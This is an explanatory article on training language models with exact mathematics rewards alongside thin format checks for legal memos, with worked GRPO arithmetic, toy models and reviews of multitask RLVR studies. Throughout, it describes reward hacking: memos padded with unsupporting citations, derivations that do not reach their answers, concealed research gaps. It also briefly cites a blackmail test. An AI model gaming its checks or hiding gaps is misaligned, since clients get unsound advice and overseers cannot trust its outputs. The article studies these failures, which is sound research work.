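# Training AI with strong rewards in one domain and only cheap checks in the others

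## The training setup and the three things that can carry over

Much of the recent skill of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics the score can be accurate, because the program can compare the model's answer with a known one. No such program exists for most professional writing. A developer who wants to train on that writing can use simple checks of form and hope that what the model learns from the accurate scores will also improve its writing. This hope depends on generalization, in which training on one kind of task changes behaviour on other kinds.

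Suppose a developer trains one model on two kinds of task. The first is competition mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The second is writing legal memos. A client asks, for example, whether it can enforce a non-compete clause against a sales manager who has moved to another state, and the model writes a few pages of analysis. No lawyer reads these memos. A script gives a reward of 1 if a memo has the four required headings, is 800 to 1,500 words long, and contains at least five citations in the standard format. Mathematics is the richly supervised domain, because the reward closely tracks what the developer wants. Legal memos are a thinly supervised domain, and the script is a validity check, meaning a cheap automatic test of an output's form or surface features.

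### How the model gets its training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and so picks up how proofs, contracts and legal memos usually read. Its pretraining prior is the behaviour it would show after this stage alone. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good responses and trains the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning uses scores for responses the model itself writes, so it doesn't need examples to imitate. A verifier is any program or model that supplies those scores.

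Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training method in which a program checks each answer against a reference answer or a set of tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the existing recipe for learning from human feedback and replaced its learned reward model with a checking function. *Tulu 3* applied the method to mathematics and to instructions that a program can confirm, such as a word limit. Both of the developer's checks are therefore verifiable in the loose sense, but they differ in how much a pass proves.

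Xu, He and colleagues (2026) define this difference precisely in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Under what they call one-sided verifiability, a failed check is reliable evidence of a fault, but a passed check means only that the check found no fault. For example, a memo without citations is defective, but one with five citations could still be worthless. When they used a checker of format and simple constraints on a four-billion-parameter model's answers to logic puzzles, 73% of the answers that passed were wrong.

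Two other kinds of verifier are meant to judge quality where no reference answer exists. A reward model is trained on human preferences, typically people's choices of the better of two responses, and then scores whole responses by itself. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge model applies to a response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each criterion has a weight, and the score is the combined weight of the desirable criteria the response meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models on medicine and science, where a good answer has to satisfy several criteria at once, which a simple right-or-wrong mark does not capture.

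How much a rubric tests depends on its criteria. "Cites at least five authorities" only repeats the check in the developer's script, while "Recognizes that the answer depends on which state's law governs" requires the judge to understand the case. *LexReward* (2026) makes the related point that when existing legal rewards assess only selected aspects of an answer, it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better legal analysis or just length and fluency.

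### The objective

The developer's training objective is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi)=w_0\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_0,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v_k(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, which produces a response $y$ to a task $x$. $D_0$ is the collection of mathematics problems, and $r$ is the exact reward on them. Each $D_k$ is a thinly supervised domain with its own validity check $v_k$. The running example has only one such domain, the memos. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks and responses, and the weights $w$ set how much each domain counts. Many developers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point.

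Let $q(x,y)$ be the quality a careful lawyer would find in a memo. This is the true reward, but it does not appear in $J$. Training instead optimizes the script's verdict, the proxy reward.

Real training runs mix rewards in this way. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on equal shares of mathematics problems and chat requests. They scored the mathematics with a rule and the chat responses with a reward model, whose scores they divided by 20 to bring them closer to the rule's scale. So even the chat responses were scored for quality. In law, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, combined a primary reward for accuracy with auxiliary checks on such things as tags, citation format and language style, and dropped each auxiliary check once performance on held-out cases stopped improving. They could measure accuracy because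 their tasks, such as predicting a criminal charge, came with answers from judicial documents. The memo is thinly supervised because nobody has supplied a reward for accuracy, not because it is about law.

### Why developers accept thin checks

Reinforcement learning needs scores faster than a panel of lawyers could produce them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on legal questions. The experiment was small, taking about four hours on a single chip, but it called the reward function some 15,000 times. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each response would need 2,500 hours to produce that many scores.

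Experts write one rubric per question and a judge model applies it to every response, which spreads the cost, but rubrics are still expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues paid three experts between 44 and 74 US dollars each per question to write reference answers and criteria. The 872 questions cost about 154,000 dollars in total, and ten thousand training questions at that price would cost nearly 1.8 million. *PLawBench* (2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, reports an average of three hours of expert work per item.

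Large laboratories can afford such sums, and some evidently pay them. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes how the start-up Mercor places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to turn their judgement into training data. Money is therefore probably not the whole explanation for frontier laboratories. Some judgements are not yet available at the time of training. For example, a court may have to rule before anyone knows whether the advice on the non-compete clause was sound. Competent lawyers disagree on other questions, and *PLawBench* notes that legal reasoning often has no single correct answer.

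Learned judges also carry a risk of reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns strategies that raise the score while real quality stalls or falls. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept neural reward models out of its training on reasoning tasks after observing that they are prone to this problem. A script is crude, but a developer can read it and predict many of the ways it will fail.

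Even in the rich domain, simple rules can't check every answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that in a large collection of exam questions, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that such rules could check. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. Most proofs and explanations can't be checked this way.

The difficulty predates today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The designer cares how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that after every training episode, so the designer settles for a quick check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

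### Competence, shortcuts and values

To tell whether anything carried over from mathematics, one has to compare the developer's model with a model trained identically on the same memos but without the mathematics reward. Any differences between the two models' memos come from the mathematics training, and they can be of three kinds.

Competence transfer is a gain in the true quality of the memos, $q$. Suppose the model learned from mathematics to test each step before relying on it. When it writes about the non-compete clause, it notices that the answer depends on which state's law governs, and works through both possibilities. The client gets a better memo, even though the model was never rewarded for writing one.

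A shortcut is a strategy that earns the proxy reward without doing what the developer intended. Shortcut transfer happens when the model learns a shortcut under one reward and applies it under another. For example, the mathematics program compares only final answers, so the model may have learned to write a plausible number under a derivation that does not lead to it. The corresponding memo passes the script by attaching five tidy citations to claims that the cited cases do not support. A model can also discover this trick from the memo script alone, which is ordinary reward hacking inside the thin domain. The twin would do that too, so comparing the model with the twin distinguishes ordinary reward hacking from shortcut transfer.

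Value transfer is a change in how the model treats considerations that neither reward measures. In the running example, the relevant consideration is honesty about what the memo does not establish. An honest memo would tell the client that the model found no decision from the courts of the manager's new state, and that the conclusion rests on a case from a neighbouring state. Lawyers would count this as part of a good memo, and Chen and colleagues include avoiding overconfident advice among their criteria. Honesty still deserves separate treatment from skill, because skilled writers can be better at hiding gaps, and even a mediocre memo can be frank about its limits.

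None of these differences has to show up in $J$. The table compares two imaginary models, with invented figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics problems answered correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Memos that pass the script | 100% | 100% |
| Memos that a lawyer would accept | 70% | 30% |
| Memos whose citations do not support their claims | 5% | 60% |
| Memos with a gap in the research that admit it | 80% | 10% |

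Both models score $0.9\,w_0 + w_1$. The script checks only headings, length and the number and format of citations, so replacing any memo with another that has the same surface features leaves $J$ unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't favor A or B. Other factors determine which one the developer gets, such as the pretraining prior, the fine-tuning examples and what the model learned from the mathematics reward. The last three rows can also vary separately. A third model might write memos that lawyers usually accept and conceal the gap whenever there is one.

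Measured results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Yin and colleagues trained eight versions of one small model with different mixtures of prompts and rewards. The eight scored between 77.6% and 81.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems, but between 29.9% and 61.2% on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares open-ended answers with those of a reference model. Because the eight did not all have the same reward, these results don't test the table directly, but they do show that models with similar mathematics scores can differ widely in open-ended quality.

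For values, the closest evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that after Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to a blackmail test, it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test, which was designed to elicit it. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios.

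### Real cases and near neighbours

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the purest real example involving competence. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded it only for correct answers and proper format on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, and found it limited in writing and open-domain questions. The final DeepSeek-R1, which also had fine-tuning and rewards for general helpfulness, scored only two points higher on a mathematics competition (79.8% against 77.9%) but far higher on AlpacaEval (87.6% against 24.7%). Claude 4 is an example involving values. Kutasov and colleagues say that nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for it took place in chat, while users also relied on the model to act through software tools.

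Evidence from training with weak supervision in every domain does not settle questions about training with a strong reward in one domain, or vice versa. Sahoo and Shenk trained a model for law using only a weak reward, which counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether answers were correct. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. They ran the experiment once, and a cap of 256 tokens, or word fragments, on each response may have cut many answers off. The result suggests that rewarding surface features can reduce accuracy. The experiment did not test whether adding an accurate mathematics reward would have prevented the decline in legal accuracy or made the model better at padding its legal answers.

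This setup also differs from what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the model receives the true reward on a small fraction of episodes. If a lawyer graded one memo in a hundred, chosen at random, the developer could use those grades to learn when the script's results are reliable. In the running example the lawyer grades no memos, so every accurate reward comes from mathematics, and the memos improve only if something the model learns there applies to law.

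## What training signal reaches the weakly checked domains

The script that checks the legal memos affects training only through differences in score. All passing memos score the same, and as the model learns the format, nearly every memo passes. Most of what the model learns about writing memos must therefore come from something other than the script.

### One update, step by step

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same task, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write the result, called the advantage of response $i$, as

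$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\varepsilon}$$

The advantage is positive for a response that scored above the group's average and negative for one that scored below it. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal.

Suppose the model writes eight memos about the non-compete clause and six pass the script. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing memo gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58, and each failing memo gets −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +0.54 and −1.62.)

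The algorithm then changes the model's parameters $\theta$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the core of the step:

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make memo $y_i$ more likely, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. So the step makes the six passing memos more likely and the two failing ones less likely. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

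Suppose two of the six passing memos correctly identify which state's law governs and the other four get it wrong. All six have an advantage of +0.58, so the update reinforces each wrong analysis as strongly as each right one, and there are twice as many wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* assigns a response's advantage to every token in it, so a sound paragraph and an invented citation in the same memo also get equal reinforcement. One of the two failing memos might be the best of the eight and still get −1.73 because it ran to 1,520 words, 20 over the limit.

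The developer can't reduce this effect by shrinking the reward. If a pass earned 0.1 instead of 1, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the advantages would hardly change. To give memos less weight, the developer has to include fewer of them or scale down their part of the update directly.

### When every memo passes

If all eight memos pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The script then has no effect on the model, whether the memos are excellent or worthless. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the same problem in mathematics. As training went on, the model solved a growing number of problems on every attempt, and those problems stopped contributing to the gradient. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, where the model has learned to get the answers right, but in the memo domain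 it has only learned the format.

How soon the signal fades depends on the pass rate. If each memo passes independently with probability 75%, all eight memos pass in about 10% of groups. That share rises to about 66% at a 95% pass rate and 92% at a 99% pass rate.

The mixed groups that remain also produce stronger updates for their failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. With seven passes and one failure, the failing memo gets an advantage of −2.65. Late in training, then, the script rarely affects the updates, but when it does, it strongly penalizes whatever still makes an occasional memo fail. *DAPO* discards unanimous groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full of mixed ones. That makes sense when a failure means a wrong answer, but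 with the memos it would use extra computing power to find the last formatting mistakes.

### What settles the model's behaviour instead

The script provides little training signal, so how the model writes memos depends on its pretraining prior, spillover from the mathematics training, and any bias in the check.

The prior matters because an update can only reweight what the model already writes. Rad and colleagues show that in their model of GRPO, a type of response with zero initial probability never appears. If the model never writes a careful memo, the script cannot reward one. They also find that when several types of response are equally correct, training converges on the one that was most likely at the start. The script gives sloppy and careful memos the same score if they pass. So if most of the passing memos are sloppy at the start, even an unbiased script can make sloppy memos dominate,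 as the group with four wrong analyses and two right ones illustrates.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a similar pressure for any wrong answer that a verifier accepts. The pressure grows with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but a second term, which depends on how similar the relevant updates are, can cancel or reverse it.

Experiments with random rewards suggest how much a model's starting point can matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Math models improved markedly on a standard mathematics test after training with randomly assigned rewards. Some researchers suspect that training reinforced memorized test answers, and others point to a bias in how the algorithm limits its updates. Under either explanation, the gain came from the model or the algorithm, because the rewards contained no information about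 which answers were right. If the developer penalizes drift, the penalty also pulls the model toward its starting behaviour, even when every advantage is zero. A later section covers the evidence that models revert to their pretraining prior.

Spillover happens because the model uses the same parameters for mathematics and memos. An update that makes a correct proof more likely also changes the probability of every sentence in a memo, usually by a small amount. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the change on one prompt as a sum over all the training samples. Each sample contributes in proportion to its reward and to its similarity to the prompt, as measured by the empirical neural tangent kernel. Part of that measure compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. In two models with about three billion parameters, the average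 cosine similarity between representations of different samples was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Good habits may not spread even when similarity is high. Tomihari shows that when all representations are this alike, their part of the update mainly raises the probability of whatever tokens the model wrote in the rewarded sample, regardless of context. A habit like checking each step before relying on it has to spread through the other part of the measure, which depends on how the representations themselves change. Spillover can also be harmful, for example if mathematics rewards a terse style that leaves out things a client needs to know. The next section covers research on updates that pull shared parameters in opposite directions.

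The amount of spillover depends on what the model has already learned. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on just eight mathematics problems. By the time its training reward levelled off, a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining had gained 29.7 points on a mathematics test and 10.5 on a set of hard science problems. A Llama model gained 10.8 and 3.9. The two models differ in more than their pretraining, but further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model behave more like Qwen. However, science problems with known answers are much closer to mathematics than a legal memo is.

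A check is biased if good and bad work pass at different rates. The script is biased if careful memos tend to exceed 1,500 words. *DAPO* describes a similar problem in mathematics, where the default penalty for answers that hit the length limit could punish sound reasoning just for being long. When the team stopped training on those answers, the model's score on a competition test rose from 30 to 36. Bias can also help. If careful lawyers cite more cases than careless ones, requiring five citations favours careful memos.

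### A toy model of spillover against bias

A toy example with invented numbers shows how these influences combine. Suppose that at the start, half the model's memos are careful and half are sloppy. Sloppy memos pass the script 95% of the time, but careful memos pass only 80% of the time because they are long and the length limit cuts some of them off.

Let $c$ be the share of careful memos. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, each type grows at a rate equal to its own success minus the average success. If success is the pass rate, then

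$$\frac{dc}{dt}=c\,(0.80-\bar f),\qquad \bar f=0.80\,c+0.95\,(1-c)$$

The log-odds of careful work, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, change at a constant rate of 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 per unit of time. They start at 0, since the share starts at 50%. After 20 units they have fallen to −3, a share of $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 5%. Careful memos become rare because they pass slightly less often, even though the script has no rule against them.

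Now let spillover from mathematics raise the log-odds of careful work by $s$ per unit of time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}=s-0.15$$

Careful work gains ground only if $s$ is greater than 0.15.

| Spillover $s$ | Net change in log-odds per unit | Careful memos after 20 units | Memos that pass after 20 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.15 | 5% | 94% |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | 27% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
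| 0.20 | +0.05 | 73% | 84% |

The pass rate starts at 87.5%, so it rises when careful work disappears and falls when careful work becomes more common. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would prefer the worst of these four runs.

The model treats spillover as constant, which has some support. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one training example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. But the mathematics updates shrink as the AI masters its problems. Suppose spillover is 0.30 for the first ten units and then stops. The careful share rises to 82% after ten units, then falls to 50% after twenty and 18% after thirty. Lawyers who read the memos at the ten-unit mark would conclude, correctly at that point, that mathematics training had worked.

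Replicator dynamics are also a simplification of GRPO. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO, the check's effect on the log-odds has an extra factor, which shrinks as one type becomes dominant. With that factor and no spillover, the careful share is still about 13% after 20 units and takes more than twice as long to reach 5%. The share moves in the same direction, because the direction depends only on which kind of response passes more often. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the scores of a three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose during training when correct programs were more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward, and fell when they were less likely to.

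### The economics of measured and unmeasured tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

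Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the answer depends on how the two kinds of effort interact. Let task 1 be measured and task 2 unmeasured. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which more effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is the amount by which effort on task 2 raises its own marginal cost. If the measurement of task 1 is exact, their formula for the best incentive on it reduces to

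$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

When $B_1=B_2=C_{22}=1$ and the tasks compete, with $C_{12}=0.5$, the employer should pay 0.5 for each unit of measured work, half its value. If effort on one task makes the other easier, with $C_{12}=-0.5$, the best rate is 1.5. In the extreme case, where one task can fully replace the other in the worker's day and the unmeasured task is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no incentive. This result assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

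For the developer, mathematics is the measured task and legal quality is the unmeasured one. The pretraining prior corresponds to willing work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory directly to AI. They assume that a model divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality and that the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the model never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into the uncovered dimensions, and usually puts in less. From this they conclude that reward hacking is structurally inevitable.

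Within a single memo, citations and explanation compete for a fixed budget. The model has at most 1,500 words, so those it uses on a fifth citation aren't available for explaining the law of the manager's new state. Mathematics and memos compete in the same way for computing time during the training run. Shared parameters can add a further conflict if an update that improves proofs damages legal writing.

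Unlike a teacher with a limited working day, a trained network does not have to divide its time between mathematics problems and memos, and training can make it more capable at both. Skills learned in one domain can therefore help in the other. A habit of testing each step, for example, may improve a memo a great deal with little downside. Wang and Huang concede that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on measured ones when the same effort improves both, though they argue that some shortfall remains as long as the overlap is imperfect. Their theorem also compares the model with an ideal allocation of effort, so it does not show that mathematics training makes the memos worse than they would have been without it, which is what the developer wants to know.

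*DeepSeekMath* reports both patterns in a small model, though in pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. A model trained on code and then mathematics solved 21.9% of a set of school mathematics problems without tools, against 19.1% for one trained on general text and then mathematics. Mixing code and mathematics in a single stage gave a score of 17.6%, below the 20.5% from mathematics alone. But the mixed model did much better than the mathematics-only model when they could solve the problems by writing programs (19.7% against 11.4%). The team suggests that a model with 1.3 billion parameters may be too small to absorb both subjects at once. Whether two skills compete seems to depend on model size and training order as well as on the skills.

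### Many models with the same score

The more general problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Which of these models it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. D'Amour and colleagues varied such details while repeatedly training image classifiers, medical systems and language models. The resulting models scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests designed to probe particular behaviours.

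They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong behaviour and every run goes wrong in the same way. The memo domain can have either problem. In the toy model without spillover, the failure is structural because the script favours sloppy work, and a new random seed won't change that. When all the memos pass, the script doesn't favour any behaviour over another, so two runs that differ only in their seed could end up with quite different habits in legal work.

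More data from the same check does not show whether it accepts wrong responses. Moya and colleagues prove this for RLVR by comparing a situation in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier's scores are identical in both, and so are the gradients, the updates and everything else in the training record, so a monitor that relies on that record alone would raise the alarm equally often in both. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but the bad memos that pass would be no easier to identify if the script also failed some good ones. The mathematics scores contain no information about the law either, so the developer needs information from outside the training record, such as a lawyer's grades on a sample of the memos.

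## What multitask learning and domain generalization research shows

In the toy model, the outcome depended on the spillover rate $s$, which the developer could not know in advance. Researchers in two older fields of machine learning study versions of this problem. In multitask learning, they train one model on several tasks and test whether training on each task improves performance on the others. In domain generalization, they test whether a model trained in some settings will work in a new one. The classic results in both fields come from image classifiers, simulated robots and video games, but researchers ran similar experiments in 2026 on language models trained with RLVR.

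### When tasks help or hurt each other

Transfer is positive when training on one task improves another, and negative when it makes the other worse. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed that much negative transfer comes from conflicting gradients. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative.

Suppose the developer's model had only two parameters. The mathematics reward rises fastest in the direction (3, 0), and the script's reward rises fastest in the direction (−1, 1). The dot product of these two gradients is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3, which is negative, so they conflict. Ordinary joint training adds the gradients and moves the model in the direction (2, 1). For a small step, the change in each reward is proportional to the dot product of the step with that reward's gradient, which is 6 for mathematics and −1 for the script. The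 mathematics reward rises and the script's reward falls because the mathematics gradient is larger.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j\qquad\text{if } g_i\cdot g_j<0$$

The mathematics gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to the script's original gradient, and the script's gradient becomes (0, 1). Their sum is (1.5, 2.5), and a step in that direction now raises both rewards.

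This doesn't necessarily help the client. Suppose the length limit makes the script score sloppy memos higher, as in the toy model. Real quality then improves in the direction (1, −1), opposite to the script's gradient.

| Update | Step | Mathematics reward | Script's score | Real memo quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 | +1 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1 | −1 |

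In this example the conflict was protecting the memos, and PCGrad removes that protection. PCGrad also has no effect once every memo passes, even if the mathematics gradient is damaging legal writing, because that gradient then has nothing to conflict with.

Gradients from different tasks can conflict even when all the rewards are accurate, but the conflict is not always harmful. Yu and colleagues argue that it does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the reward surface curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other one more. They tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button. An ordinary jointly trained agent learned fewer than half of the tasks, whether there were 10 or 50. An agent trained with PCGrad learned all of the 10 and about 70% of the 50. Agents trained separately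 on each task eventually did as well, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Whether transfer between the tasks was positive or negative therefore depended on the training method.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its success depends on projecting the gradients in random order. This suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

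### How much variety an agent needs

Another early result shows that a skill can look general and still be narrow. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games, including CoinRun, with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents strongly overfit small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

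Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game. Larger networks generalized better.

These agents started with no knowledge, so the figure of 10,000 doesn't apply to a language model that has read much of the internet. Rahman and colleagues' Qwen model, for example, improved on a mathematics test after training on just eight problems. Procgen is still a useful warning about what counts as a test of generalization, because its new levels keep the same rules and reward. A developer who tests a model on unseen competition problems is likewise testing it on new levels of the same game, and would need a task such as writing a legal memo to test it on a different one.

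### Joint training of language models

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the most direct update to this work, compares two ways of teaching one model several skills with RLVR. The researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14 million examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. In one version, they mixed all five domains in a single run of 1,000 steps. In the other, they trained five specialists for 400 steps each, then combined them by either merging their weights or training one model to imitate them.

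Across nine benchmarks, the mixed model averaged 61.2 and the best combination of specialists averaged 61.6, but the mixed run used only 58% as much computing time. When the researchers cut each specialist's training to 200 steps, so that both approaches used 1,000 steps in total, the combined specialists averaged 57.0. Negative transfer was therefore small overall, though it varied from problem to problem. Compared with mathematics training alone, adding the other domains raised accuracy on one competition problem from 5% to 55% and lowered it on another from 81% to 58%.

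The specialists' scores outside their own domains are more relevant to the developer:

| Reinforcement learning on | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Tool use (BFCL v3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting model) | 56.0 | 42.7 | 79.5 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics only | 77.7 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction following only | 67.8 | 49.6 | 90.9 | 50.6 |
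| Tool use only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| All five domains | 81.2 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 60.7 |

Mathematics training improved science by almost 16 points, more than science training did, but barely affected instruction following or tool use. None of the other four domains improved tool use much by itself, but the mixed model used tools slightly better than the tool specialist. *To Mix or To Merge* concludes that other domains start to help once the model is also rewarded for practising tool use. The developer's model does practise writing memos, but its reward for doing so contains much less information than the tool-use reward, which checks whether the agent left its environment in the right state.

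The instruction-following results are surprising because the reward was only a validity check. A program checked each response for things like keywords, length and formatting, and gave a reward only if the response met every constraint in the prompt. Training on this check alone raised the mathematics score by almost 12 points. Reinforcement learning in general probably doesn't explain the gain, since the same number of steps on tool use added less than two points. Perhaps the model learned to keep track of several requirements at once, or to finish its answers more reliably, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It does show that training on a limited check can help in another domain. However, the prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot, and none of the nine benchmarks measured whether answers to such prompts improved. For the developer, this means the script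 might improve the mathematics, but its effect on the memos is unknown.

The mixed model also lost a skill that the benchmarks didn't cover. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer, asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer, and scored these judgements against the truth. The starting model scored 83.3 on average, the mathematics specialist 77.0 and the mixed model 58.1. A model made by merging the specialists' weights kept most of the skill, scoring 82.3. The team used only one prompt for this test, so the size of the drop may depend on its wording. Still, this kind of damage should worry the developer, because the mixed model's benchmark scores didn't reveal it.

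### Choosing domains by how much they help

If some domains help the others more, a developer could train on them more often. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, built a curriculum that does this automatically. Their reasoning starts from a first-order approximation. If a training step on domain $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, the loss on domain $j$ becomes

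$$L_j(\theta-\eta g_i)\approx L_j(\theta)-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$$

A positive dot product predicts that the step helps domain $j$, and a negative one predicts harm. The curriculum keeps a compressed running average of each domain's gradient and calculates that average's mean cosine similarity with the other domains' averages. It combines this similarity with a measure of how much the model is currently learning from the domain to get a score, and samples high-scoring domains more often. The extra calculations add less than 1% to training time.

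Yang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, code generation, logic puzzles, science, questions about tables, and simulation, in which the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs without running it. Averaged over the six domains, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33.9% with the method and 31.8% when the domains were sampled evenly. A Llama model with three billion parameters scored 31.3% and 29.2%, respectively. A curriculum based only on how much the model was learning scored slightly higher than even sampling on Qwen (32.1%) and lower on Llama (28.5%).

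Mathematics was one of the least helpful domains to train on. Training on tables alone improved simulation by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of mathematics training improved it by only 5.0. The gradients for mathematics and code aligned weakly or negatively with almost every other domain, and most negatively with each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base models had already seen so much mathematics and code that further training only sharpened existing skills. A developer whose only accurate reward is in mathematics may therefore see little improvement in other domains.

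*To Mix or To Merge* reports more favourable results. Mathematics and code improved each other, and the weight changes from the two specialist models pointed in somewhat similar directions. The studies used different models and training data, and one compared gradients during training while the other compared total weight changes. Gradient alignment also predicts final performance imperfectly. Yang and colleagues' curriculum sampled mathematics less than the other domains, yet both models scored higher on a standard mathematics test than with even sampling, by 0.5 points for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama.

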